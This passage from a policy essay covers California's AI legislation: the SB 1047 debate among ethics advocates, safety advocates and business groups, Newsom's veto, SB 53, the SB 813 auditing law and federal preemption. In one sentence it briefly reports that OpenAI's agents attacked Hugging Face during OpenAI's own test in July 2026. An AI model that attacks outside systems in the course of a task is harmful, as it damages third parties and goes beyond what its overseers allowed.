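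The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) took a "support if amended" position, but the changes it requested in its letter of 26 March were major. It wanted legislators to refocus the bill on CalCompute and to fund the cluster fully so that it would not depend on the companies it was competing with. These changes would presumably have removed most of the bill's safety duties.

The foundation wrote that asking developers to assess risks "should be standard", but it objected to criminal penalties for developers whose predictions turned out to be wrong, and to undefined phrases such as "unsafe behavior". It also had privacy concerns about a rule that would make cloud companies collect information on customers and keep records for seven years. In the June version, this rule applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have affected very few people.

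The foundation's representative repeated the label at the June hearing without listing any conditions, according to CalMatters. Legislators later met one of the March objections by removing the penalty for perjury, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. But they moved away from the foundation's main request by reducing CalCompute to an unfunded plan.

Mozilla effectively opposed the bill without saying so. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all promote open AI models, praised CalCompute but asked for significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". As the bill went to Governor Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged many positive amendments but asked him to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks", which he could hardly do while signing the bill. Yet people from Mozilla had joined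 DAIR and AI Now in writing the 2023 brief that asked the EU to regulate model developers.

The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that wants companies to disclose their training data, had admired the original bill. By late August its founders were calling it a cautionary tale, though they hoped it would be a foundation for better laws if it passed.

The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have no known public position on SB 1047, although critics of the bill cited work by Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists. The Assembly committee quoted the TechEquity principles, but these are not an endorsement of the bill. It is therefore unclear what these people and organisations thought of it.

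### Did the bill ignore present harms?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that a focus on long-term catastrophe draws attention away from harms "that are directly before us". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, wrote in a letter that CalChamber quotes that the bill largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks", including misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

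The retailer's biased hiring tool from the debate over the AI Act shows this description of the bill was accurate. If the tool's underlying language model cost $20 million to train, SB 1047 would not have covered it. If it cost $200 million, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, but could have ignored the bias. The whistleblower clauses would not have helped much either, because they protected people who reported violations of the bill or a risk of critical harm. An engineer who reported the bias would have had to rely on existing law, which mainly protects people who report violations of state law, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

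AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions from the same session, would have applied to this tool directly. It had no obvious bearing on a chatbot that helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen, because the chatbot isn't making a decision about an applicant, tenant or patient. The two bills covered such different problems that legislators didn't need to choose between them. In the 80-member Assembly, 50 members voted for AB 2930 and 48 for SB 1047, so at least 18 must have voted for both.

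Wiener relied on this division of labour. In Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, he pointed to other bills on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes and said, "You can't do everything in one bill." That was a good answer in July, when AB 2930 was still pending, but it was less reassuring after that bill failed in the Senate, because advocates who had relied on it had nothing to replace it.

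Lofgren's letter was less accurate about the harms the bill covered, which she called "hypothetical existential risks". In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) reports that Wiener and two leaders of the sponsoring organisations were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. Such catastrophes would also hurt many of the people whom ethics advocates want to protect, so the bill was still relevant to them even though it left out discrimination.

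### Rules for models or rules for uses

Another objection was that the law should regulate what people do with AI instead of the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for this view in an article that the Electronic Frontier Foundation quoted at length. They tested language models and found that they could write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. But the text of a phishing email can be identical to a normal message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the link or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer couldn't prevent its model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing any emails.

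Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research team, used the same article to argue against SB 1047. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he compares a model to an electric motor. An inspector can't tell whether a blender is safe by looking only at its motor, and the same motor could go into many other machines. Mozilla and its partners compared models to word processors, whose makers can't promise that nobody will use them to write a ransom note. Chamber of Progress said the bill was like prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang.

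These comparisons work well for harm that depends on context. The retailer decides how to use its hiring tool, so a law on such tools should apply to the retailer.

Rules on uses work less well if a terrorist asks a model to solve the last technical problem in making a biological weapon. Using the weapon is already illegal, and someone planning mass murder won't carry out an impact assessment, so a rule on uses would mostly punish people after the attack. If the terrorist uses the developer's own chatbot, no other company is involved, and only the developer can prevent the model from helping. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, test what the model knows, refuse certain requests and protect the model from theft.

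An attacker could still use an innocent-looking message to break into a power company, but SB 1047 did not require developers to prevent every crime. The June version's definition of critical harm excluded harm caused by information that was already publicly accessible, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill also required only "reasonable assurance," which it said did not mean full or practical certainty. Lovely cites this definition to show that opponents exaggerated the bill's demands, while Mozilla and its partners cite it as an example of vagueness. Both have a point, because a flexible standard protects a developer that took sensible precautions but makes it hard for the developer to know in advance whether a court will agree that they were sensible.

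The claim that regulators should leave models alone also conflicts with what leading ethics advocates had asked for. In the 2023 brief on the AI Act, Gebru and her co-authors wanted developers to be accountable for their data and design choices, regardless of who later used the model. They could still consistently oppose making developers liable for crimes others commit with a model, since a developer chooses its training data but not how customers use the model. This objection would be narrower than Ng's because developers would remain responsible for faults they build in.

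Models can also cause harm before they have any customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's own test. A law covering only finished products would not have applied, but SB 1047 covered a developer's use of a covered model before release. The attack was much smaller than a critical harm, so the bill might not have led to a penalty, but it would have required the developer to prepare security measures and a way to shut the model down.

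### Open models and the power of large companies

Mozilla objected mainly because it feared SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open models and leave AI "closed and consolidated in the hands of a few large, tech companies". Anyone can download and adapt an open model, so a university can study a leading one without asking permission, and a start-up can build on it without paying for access. Mozilla and its partners argued that openness also protects civil rights, because researchers and civil society can test a model's behaviour for themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that unclear rules would leave only the richest companies able to comply.

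This objection was the closest to AI Now's view of the industry, and it deserves a more careful answer than Wiener's usual reply that the bill didn't cover small companies. The weak version was that small developers would have to comply directly. Mozilla and its partners warned that start-ups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold. But for the bill to cover them, those developers would also have had to spend $100 million on one training run, and a state agency couldn't have lowered that figure.

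Another weak argument against the bill concerned its shutdown rule. In Fortune (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called SB 1047 "overly and arbitrarily restrictive" and warned that a "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models. But the June amendments only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled, so a student's downloaded copy would have kept working. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the shutdown rule among the provisions opponents had misdescribed.

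The Assembly committee itself raised a more serious problem, fine-tuning. The June version of the bill would have made the original developer responsible for versions of a model that others fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared a leaked estimate of GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples can begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee counted those examples as about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original data, so a stranger could remove a model's safeguards with very little work.

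A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the customer, but it can do neither once it has published the model. Ng considered it unfair to hold developers of open models to a standard that nobody knew how to meet. A safety advocate would conclude instead that a developer should not publish a model if a stranger could easily make it give advice on weapons. Both sides understood this part of the bill. Publishing a model that dangerous can't be undone, but withholding a safer one deprives the public of a useful alternative to the closed models of OpenAI and Google.

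The bill's effect on concentration in the AI industry is hard to predict. The developer with the most to lose in 2024 was Meta, a large company whose Llama models people had downloaded more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. But if Meta had stopped releasing its best models, many smaller companies and researchers would have lost free access to them. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that charities, public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models. He agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, so a separate set of duties for non-commercial developers might have persuaded him to support it.

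Yoshua Bengio defended the bill against Li's criticism in Fortune (2024), calling it a "light touch and measured first step". That may have been true for a closed model with good security, but the bill could have determined whether an open model near the threshold was released to the public.

### Had the amendments left the bill too weak?

The Transparency Coalition's founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), made the opposite complaint in *California SB 1047*, arguing that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They cite the loss of the Frontier Model Division and the fact that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had done harm. They compare this limit on lawsuits to letting an oil company neglect its drilling rig until the oil spills.

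Their description was a little too harsh. The bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required audits. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explains that an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a penalty, so the state would not always have had to wait for a disaster. The version that the Assembly committee considered in June already limited court orders and damages to cases of harm or imminent risk, so the industry did not win all of these limits in August.

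But the weak penalties were a problem. Suppose a developer skips a test on a model with $100 million of training compute and thinks there is a 1% chance that this will lead to harm. The largest penalty for a first violation would be $10 million, so the expected penalty would be only $100,000, probably less than a good test would cost. The developer could also be sued if something went wrong, but a company that underestimates the danger of its own model will also underestimate its risk of being sued. Penalties for skipping the test itself would have been a better deterrent.

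Some of the pressure for this change came from Anthropic, which safety advocates had expected to support them. Anthropic wanted the state to hold a developer liable after a catastrophe if a poor safety plan had contributed to it, instead of enforcing the rules beforehand. Lovely reports that Wiener welcomed most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up early enforcement.

Eleveld and Jaisimha also feared that legislators would use a weak law as an excuse to do nothing else, on the grounds that SB 1047 "took care of all that". They preferred AB 2013, a narrower bill on transparency about training data, which they linked to misinformation and violations of privacy. Their fear was reasonable, but it can't be tested because the governor vetoed SB 1047. It was more a reason to keep campaigning after the bill passed than to reject it, because advocates who hold out for a strong bill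 may get no bill, which the companies would prefer to a weak one.

### How business groups used similar arguments

Business groups also said the legislature should address real harms instead of imaginary ones. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the group's policy director says legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and should concentrate on "real-life bad actors and harms". In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business and policy groups call the harms the bill targets "entirely theoretical" and object that it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

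The coalition cited a study which concluded that language models can't learn independently and so pose no existential threat. That conclusion doesn't rule out the attacks SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A model can help an attacker without learning new skills by itself, and an attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity. The coalition was right that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but a law can only prevent the first attack if it is in place beforehand.

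Business groups and ethics advocates used similar wording but disagreed about who causes present harm. Business groups wanted the law to punish "bad actors", meaning people who misuse a product. Ethics advocates mostly blame the companies that build AI or use it on others. The retailer with the biased hiring tool may not know about the bias and may think the tool is fairer than a human recruiter. A law against deliberate misuse would not affect the retailer or the developer whose training data caused the bias. Business groups also opposed AB 2930, which would have required companies to look for this kind of harm.

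Ng's proposals came somewhat closer to the ethics camp's. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he supports a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography and standard watermarks for AI-generated content. DAIR had asked for watermarks too, in 2023, but it also wanted developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output.

CalChamber, which led the business coalition against SB 1047, publicised Lofgren's letter, and Lovely notes that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. That is a reason to be cautious about her motives, but her list of harms the bill did not address was correct. Ethics advocates could have repeated it without helping the industry, as long as they also said which duties they wanted companies to have.

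### Did Newsom veto the bill for the ethics camp's reasons?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". The table compares his main objections to the bill with positions that ethics advocates had taken before the veto.

| Newsom's objection | What ethics advocates had asked for | Do they match? |
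|---|---|---|
| The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models | Duties for models of any size | Partly, since Newsom also worried about limiting innovation |
| It ignored high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | Rules for AI in areas such as hiring, welfare and policing | Yes |
| It applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions | Developer duties that don't depend on how a customer uses the model | No |
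| It lacked a basis in empirical evidence about AI's capabilities | A burden of proof on companies | No |

The second objection sounds most like the ethics camp's arguments, and it also resembles the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. But it was an odd reason to reject SB 1047, because the bill would not have prevented California from regulating hiring tools, and vetoing it did not help anyone those tools had rejected. Newsom said he had signed over a dozen bills on known risks. He listed election interference, misinformation, deepfakes, privacy, infrastructure and jobs, but not discrimination. AB 2930 would have addressed critical decisions about people, but it never reached him, so nobody knows whether he would have signed it.

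Newsom's first objection was partly right. Small, specialised models can be dangerous, as the drug-design experiment showed, and a law that ignores them might give the public "a false sense of security". The obvious remedy would be to add rules for those models, but Newsom suggested none and warned against holding back innovation. Lower thresholds would have placed duties on many more companies, including the start-ups that business groups said they were protecting.

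The third objection is closer to what CalChamber had told the Assembly in June. Its representative complained that a developer might have to shut down uses of a model that were not dangerous, and said, "This is not a risk-based approach." The bill's main test applied to the model, not to each of its functions. The developer of a covered model would have needed a safety assessment because the model might help someone attack a power station, but a company that used the model to summarise recipes would not have needed a separate one.

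Newsom differs most clearly from the ethics camp in demanding evidence before regulation. Companies hold much of that evidence, including their own test results. If the state waits for enough proof before it regulates, a company can delay the law by keeping those results private. SB 1047 could have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, because it would have required developers to keep detailed records of their tests and report safety incidents.

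Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Li to propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) reported that she had opposed the bill and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. He also promised to consult "ethicists", along with legislators, federal officials, technology experts and academics. He did not mention workers or the people on whom employers and public authorities use AI, although giving them a say was one of the main demands in DAIR's reply to the pause letter.

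Safety advocates blamed corporate power. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the Future of Life Institute that the companies seemed to think they should "be accountable to no one". Accountable Tech made a similar complaint in its statement.

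## One broad front or separate campaigns?

After the veto of SB 1047, safety advocates could add other groups' demands to their next bill and gain allies, or ask for less and try to win over some of SB 1047's opponents. Ethics advocates were in a similar position, since AB 2930 had died a month earlier. An older proposal called for the two camps to work together on particular measures without settling their other disagreements.

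### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) made this proposal before ChatGPT existed. It borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People reach one when they support the same measure for different reasons without settling whose reasons are right. For example, a safety advocate may want to protect whistleblowers because an engineer could reveal a dangerous model, while a union wants the same clause because employers shouldn't punish people for speaking up.

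Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and people can't resolve their underlying disagreement in time. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The countries that adopted it had very different religions and political systems, but they agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

Stix and Maas also use three cases from the history of technology to argue that experts have more influence when they cooperate:

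- **Nanotechnology:** A public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, and its researchers missed a chance to promote responsible development.
- **Recombinant DNA:** Biologists who feared that altered organisms might escape and cause disease met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set shared safety standards. Their openness encouraged public debate.
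- **Missile defence:** In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists campaigned together against anti-ballistic missile systems. They persuaded key officials and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

These cases are stronger evidence for cooperation in general than for cooperation between groups that have different reasons. The opponents of missile defence shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, and the biologists at Asilomar mostly feared the same accidents. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a closer match, but the governments that adopted it had no industry lobbying against them.

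The proposal is more convincing when Stix and Maas apply it to particular policies. For example, they suggest restricting AI tools that secretly shape what people see and believe. Ethics advocates may support this because companies and governments already use such tools to watch and steer people, while longtermists may support it because they fear one generation could use the tools to make its values permanent. Their other suggestions include rules on military AI, measures against disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

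Stix and Maas acknowledge three limits. An agreement can break down when a new question arises, because the parties never discussed how far they agreed. It can also end a debate too early, when more discussion might have led both sides to a better policy. And it may cover only vague principles, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement without changing what any company does. They therefore recommend agreeing on specific policies.

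The 2022 joint letter on the AI Act, from the Future of Life Institute and digital-rights groups, followed this advice closely. Its signatories named the duties they wanted and didn't discuss extinction.

### The argument after the veto

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" behind an omnibus AI bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing disinformation, AI ethics, and the concerns of unions and actors.

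Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, took up this question in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto. He thought SB 1047 had tried to do too much. It included rules on liability, checks on data-centre customers, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, but only liability had received much public debate. He suggested splitting the bill and asked whether California should have audits of frontier models, protection for whistleblowers at the leading companies, or some kind of transparency requirement. He expected "something sensible" to emerge if people made a serious effort on any one of them.

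Ball warned against an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders". He feared the alliance would lead to rules on every use of AI, with forms and impact assessments even for uses that pose little risk. He also described the safety movement as generally optimistic about technology, and thought it would lose that optimism by becoming another left-wing cause. But he admitted the alliance could work and might even be the easiest path, given what the public thinks of AI.

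Ball argued in part that the actors who backed SB 1047 simply disliked AI, and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Under an incompletely theorised agreement, their support would count the same whatever their reasons. But those reasons could matter for the next bill. An ally who dislikes AI in general may ask for an impact assessment every time a dentist uses it to schedule appointments, which a safety advocate would probably consider a waste of effort.

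Scott Alexander replied to Ball on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that safety advocates had already weakened SB 1047 considerably, but large companies had ignored the concessions and still claimed the bill would ruin California. So he wanted Ball to show that some group of opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker bill. In the meantime, he thought, safety advocates should compare what Ball's side and the socialists were offering and take the better deal.

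Alexander called the socialists potential "allies of convenience" and compared such a partnership to the alliance against the Nazis, in which the United States worked with socialists but stayed committed to capitalism. The comparison supports his claim that allies don't have to adopt each other's beliefs. It also illustrates the first limit that Stix and Maas describe, since the alliance broke up soon after it won.

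He had some evidence that SB 1047 was already mild. On the first trading day after the veto, the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the market. Prediction markets had put the chance of a signature at 33%, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the damage investors expected from the law. But an expected loss of 1% of these companies' value would have produced a rise of only 0.33%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movement. The share prices therefore suggest that a disaster for the industry was unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate cost.

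Polling also complicates the case for a broader front. Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. The campaign's main problem was Governor Newsom, whom Alexander believed wealthy donors had influenced. More allies would have helped only if they could put as much pressure on Newsom as the donors could.

### Why ethics advocates might join or refuse

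Wiblin and Ball discussed the alliance mainly as a decision for safety advocates, but ethics advocates would have to agree to it too. The strongest reason for them to join is liability, because someone injured by a biased medical tool and someone injured in a cyberattack both need to be able to sue the developer. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argues that much of the AI industry opposed SB 1047 because it doesn't want to be liable for harm its models cause.

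Alexander thought SB 1047 had removed another obstacle. Socialists had accused safety advocates of helping technology companies by exaggerating the power of AI, but the fight over the bill showed that safety advocates would oppose those companies when they had to. He also quoted Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, who had considered most claims about AI's disruptive potential hype until he used the technology himself. Robinson came to worry about engineered viruses and cyberattacks as well as deepfakes and authoritarian governments.

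These examples show a change in parts of the left-wing press, which doesn't represent the ethics camp. Alexander himself pointed out that Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article he quoted, is an effective altruist.

Ethics advocates also had good reasons to refuse. By joining, those who think the risk of extinction is invented, as Emily Bender does, would lend credibility to a claim they consider false. Others could point to SB 1047, in which the public computing cluster was reduced to an unfunded plan while the safety duties mostly survived. An organisation that joins a coalition for one clause needs some assurance that its partners will keep fighting for that clause when legislators cut the bill.

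Safety advocates may be reluctant for their own reasons. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said that support for SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. If that was true, an advocate who agreed to a weaker or very different bill could lose friends as well as policy goals.

### What each answer predicts

The three answers lead to different expectations about who would support a law, what the law would contain and how long the agreement would last.

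| Approach | Breadth of support | Content of the law | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on single measures (Stix and Maas) | Both camps, but only on the chosen measure | Specific duties that serve several purposes | Lasts until a new question brings out the different reasons |
| Form a broad front (raised by Wiblin, defended by Alexander) | Unions, artists and rights groups, with most companies opposed | Rules on many kinds of harm | Weakens if some members lose their clauses |
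| Pass narrow bills (Ball) | Fewer advocates, but some companies | A few light duties | Survives because companies have little reason to attack it |

An omnibus bill could also lose votes. The Assembly passed AB 2930 and SB 1047 separately, and it is not certain that a majority of members voted for both. A combined bill would have passed easily if members who liked only one half had tolerated the other, but it would have failed if most of them had not. With separate bills, each camp could win a majority without asking for the support of the other camp's backers.

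Nobody in California has fully tested Wiblin's omnibus. The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly covered one subject each, such as frontier models, automated decisions about people, biased health tools or companion chatbots, so they are better evidence about the other two approaches.

### SB 53, a smaller version of the same bargain

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. EPIC, a digital-rights group, calls it a "pared down version" of SB 1047. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. The Secure AI Project, another safety organisation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor.

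SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risk, and to follow it. They must also report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to StateScoop. The law leaves out SB 1047's strongest clause, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a company found that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, SB 1047 could have blocked the release. SB 53 would instead require the company to follow its published framework, which it writes itself.

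Legislators also removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, and send the results to the attorney general.

In exchange for these losses, the bill gained support from companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said California had "created a strong framework that balances public safety with continued innovation". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation.

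Meta was an opponent that accepted a weaker bill, which is the evidence Alexander had asked Ball for. But SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, so Alexander could still reply that a slight concession would not have been enough. Ball was also right about two of the three subjects he listed, transparency and whistleblower protection, which SB 53 combined.

SB 53 wasn't as narrow as Ball wanted, though. It kept a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which had little to do with transparency and mattered most to Economic Security California Action. Two of the original three sponsors therefore stayed together, and each kept something it wanted. The law was a smaller version of the bargain behind SB 1047, and dropping the duties companies disliked most made it acceptable to them.

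The law offered ethics advocates even less than SB 1047 had. Like SB 1047, it leaves out discrimination, and its whistleblower clause mainly helps employees who know about catastrophic dangers.

SB 53 has lasted so far and has had some influence outside California. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill that largely copies SB 53 but also requires annual audits by outside companies. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By July, the governor had signalled he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

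So starting with a narrow law didn't prevent a stronger one. But the narrow law may not be why the companies changed their minds. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the dangers of AI were now "clearly here" and called for binding tests of advanced models. A company might reach that conclusion by watching its models improve, even without SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face can't have caused the companies' support, because it happened in July and the Illinois legislature had passed the bill by late May.

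### Which audits to require, and who should do them

Legislators removed audits from several other California bills. In 2025, they cut audit clauses from SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on biased AI in health care. Advocates worried about catastrophe, discrimination and children's safety had all asked for audits and failed to get them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations gave a possible reason in a letter opposing AB 1405. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors needed professional standards, certification and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits.

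Independent auditing was an ideal subject for an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. A safety advocate wants a competent outsider to test whether a model could help an attacker, and an ethics advocate wants one to test whether a hiring tool discriminates against Muslims. Both need auditors who don't depend on the company's goodwill, and neither has to accept the other's view of which test is more important.

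Two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 were meant to provide this. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, deals with "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. But SB 813 began as a very different bill, and its supporters and opponents changed as it did.

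#### The liability shield of 2025

The bill's first version would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI products. A certificate would have protected a product's developers and users from almost all claims for injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

TechEquity, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed this version. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they imagined an armed AI drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane. If a private body had certified the drone's software, the victims' families couldn't sue its developer for negligence. They said developers needed a strong incentive to prevent scams, disinformation, bias and discrimination,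 "not to mention additional catastrophic risks".

In their letter, the groups connected the two camps' concerns more closely than most of the SB 1047 campaign did. They didn't have to rank the harms, because the shield would have weakened the incentive to prevent each of them. They also objected to giving private certifiers public authority, an objection similar to Timnit Gebru's complaint about companies policing themselves.

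Business groups opposed the same bill for reasons that had little in common with TechEquity's. The Chamber of Commerce thought that its terms were unclear and that the attorney general lacked the necessary technical expertise. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to use existing international standards and give industry a larger role. The seven registered opponents therefore wouldn't have agreed on a better bill.

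#### From a shield to a registry

McNerney first weakened the shield so that a certified developer would only be presumed to have taken proper care, and a victim could challenge that presumption with evidence. A later version dropped the presumption. The table compares three versions, using the committees' analyses and the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Provision | April 2025 | July 2026, with committee amendments | As signed, September 2026 |
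|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees private assessors? | The attorney general | A seven-member commission sets the criteria | The Government Operations Agency |
| What is an assessment worth in court? | Protection from most injury claims | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Absent from the official summary |
| What role do outsiders have? | Certifiers report how far civil society is represented | One commission seat each for civil society and workers | Working groups take input from interested parties |
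| Must developers use the assessors? | No | No | No |

Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that the law creates a standards commission, but according to the official summary of the final bill, the existing agency will do the work. This matters to ethics advocates because the commission would have guaranteed workers a voice. Workers and civil society would have held two of its seven seats, with the others going to two business representatives, an accountant, an academic and the attorney general. Under the final law, workers and civil society can join a working group, but the agency makes the decisions.

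Encode didn't want the governor to control all of the commission's members, so in July it offered to support the bill if the legislature could choose some of them. The committee agreed to let the Assembly's Speaker appoint the civil-society member and a Senate committee appoint the workers' member. About two months later, the commission was dropped from the bill.

#### Who supported the final approach

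By 1 July 2026, ten organisations supported SB 813. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, works mainly on AI safety. Encode and the Secure AI Project would support the bill if legislators amended it. The other supporters included Fathom, the children's groups Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, and Eticas, which audits algorithms for bias. Omidyar Network (2026), the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, supported both bills as a lasting framework for "AI safety and accountability".

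Two supporters of this bill had reservations about SB 1047 in 2024. Oakland Privacy asked for changes as a condition of its support, and the Transparency Coalition called SB 1047 a cautionary tale. An auditor who checks training data or privacy would be useful to both groups, which probably made this bill easier for them to accept.

DAIR and the AI Now Institute were not on the list, nor were TechEquity and the other groups that had fought the liability shield. Their opposition had helped remove the shield, and after that they registered no position, perhaps because a voluntary scheme offered them little, or because they were busy with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that would require audits and was still waiting for a Senate vote.

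The Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it, and TechNet opposed it outright. The bills directly addressed the complaint that auditors had no standards, so these groups must have had other objections. TechNet said several states were creating different rules, which would be expensive for a company that sells the same product in all of them.

The largest AI developers were more favourable. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI announced its support a few hours before Newsom signed them. They had little to lose because the framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company can choose not to hire one of the new assessors, or it can hire one and advertise the result.

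The outcome fits Ball's prediction about content and company support, but it fits Stix and Maas less well. The two camps' concerns overlapped on auditing, but the best-known ethics organisations didn't join, and the measure doesn't require anyone to have an audit. According to MLex, Bauer-Kahan said the framework would protect communities from harm and "unchecked power in the hands of a few companies". It could help do that only if another law makes audits compulsory or customers refuse to buy unaudited products.

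The disagreement that the two bills avoided will also return when officials identify standards and approve assessors' methods. SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to finish its work. Amodei wants compulsory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. TechEquity's letter began with scams, disinformation and bias. If the agency has money to develop methods for only three or four kinds of risk, the two camps will have to compete over which risks it covers or ask together for a larger budget.

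### Defending state laws and the AI Act

Campaigns to protect an existing rule should attract more groups than campaigns for a new one, and should depend less on trust between those groups. The rule already has a text, so its defenders don't have to negotiate one. Each organisation can explain the rule's value in its own way and still ask for the same vote.

The fight over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a good test of the two approaches. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It would have blocked Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as any frontier safety law like SB 53. Both camps had something to lose, and they could defend their own laws without helping to write each other's.

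More than 140 organisations signed a joint letter against the moratorium, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties sent another. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Many of these opponents were neither AI ethics nor AI safety advocates. The attorneys general, for example, were defending their own power to enforce state law. The letters are therefore better evidence of how broad a defensive campaign can become than of an alliance between the two groups.

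The victory didn't settle the matter, because supporters of preemption could keep trying and needed to succeed only once. They tried to put it into the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Company support for a state law may not carry over to such a fight. When Clark praised SB 53, he also said that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". A company that holds this view might help pass a state law and later support a federal one that replaces it. Ball's approach therefore has a weakness if it depends on companies to last, because they could prefer a different law within a year or two.

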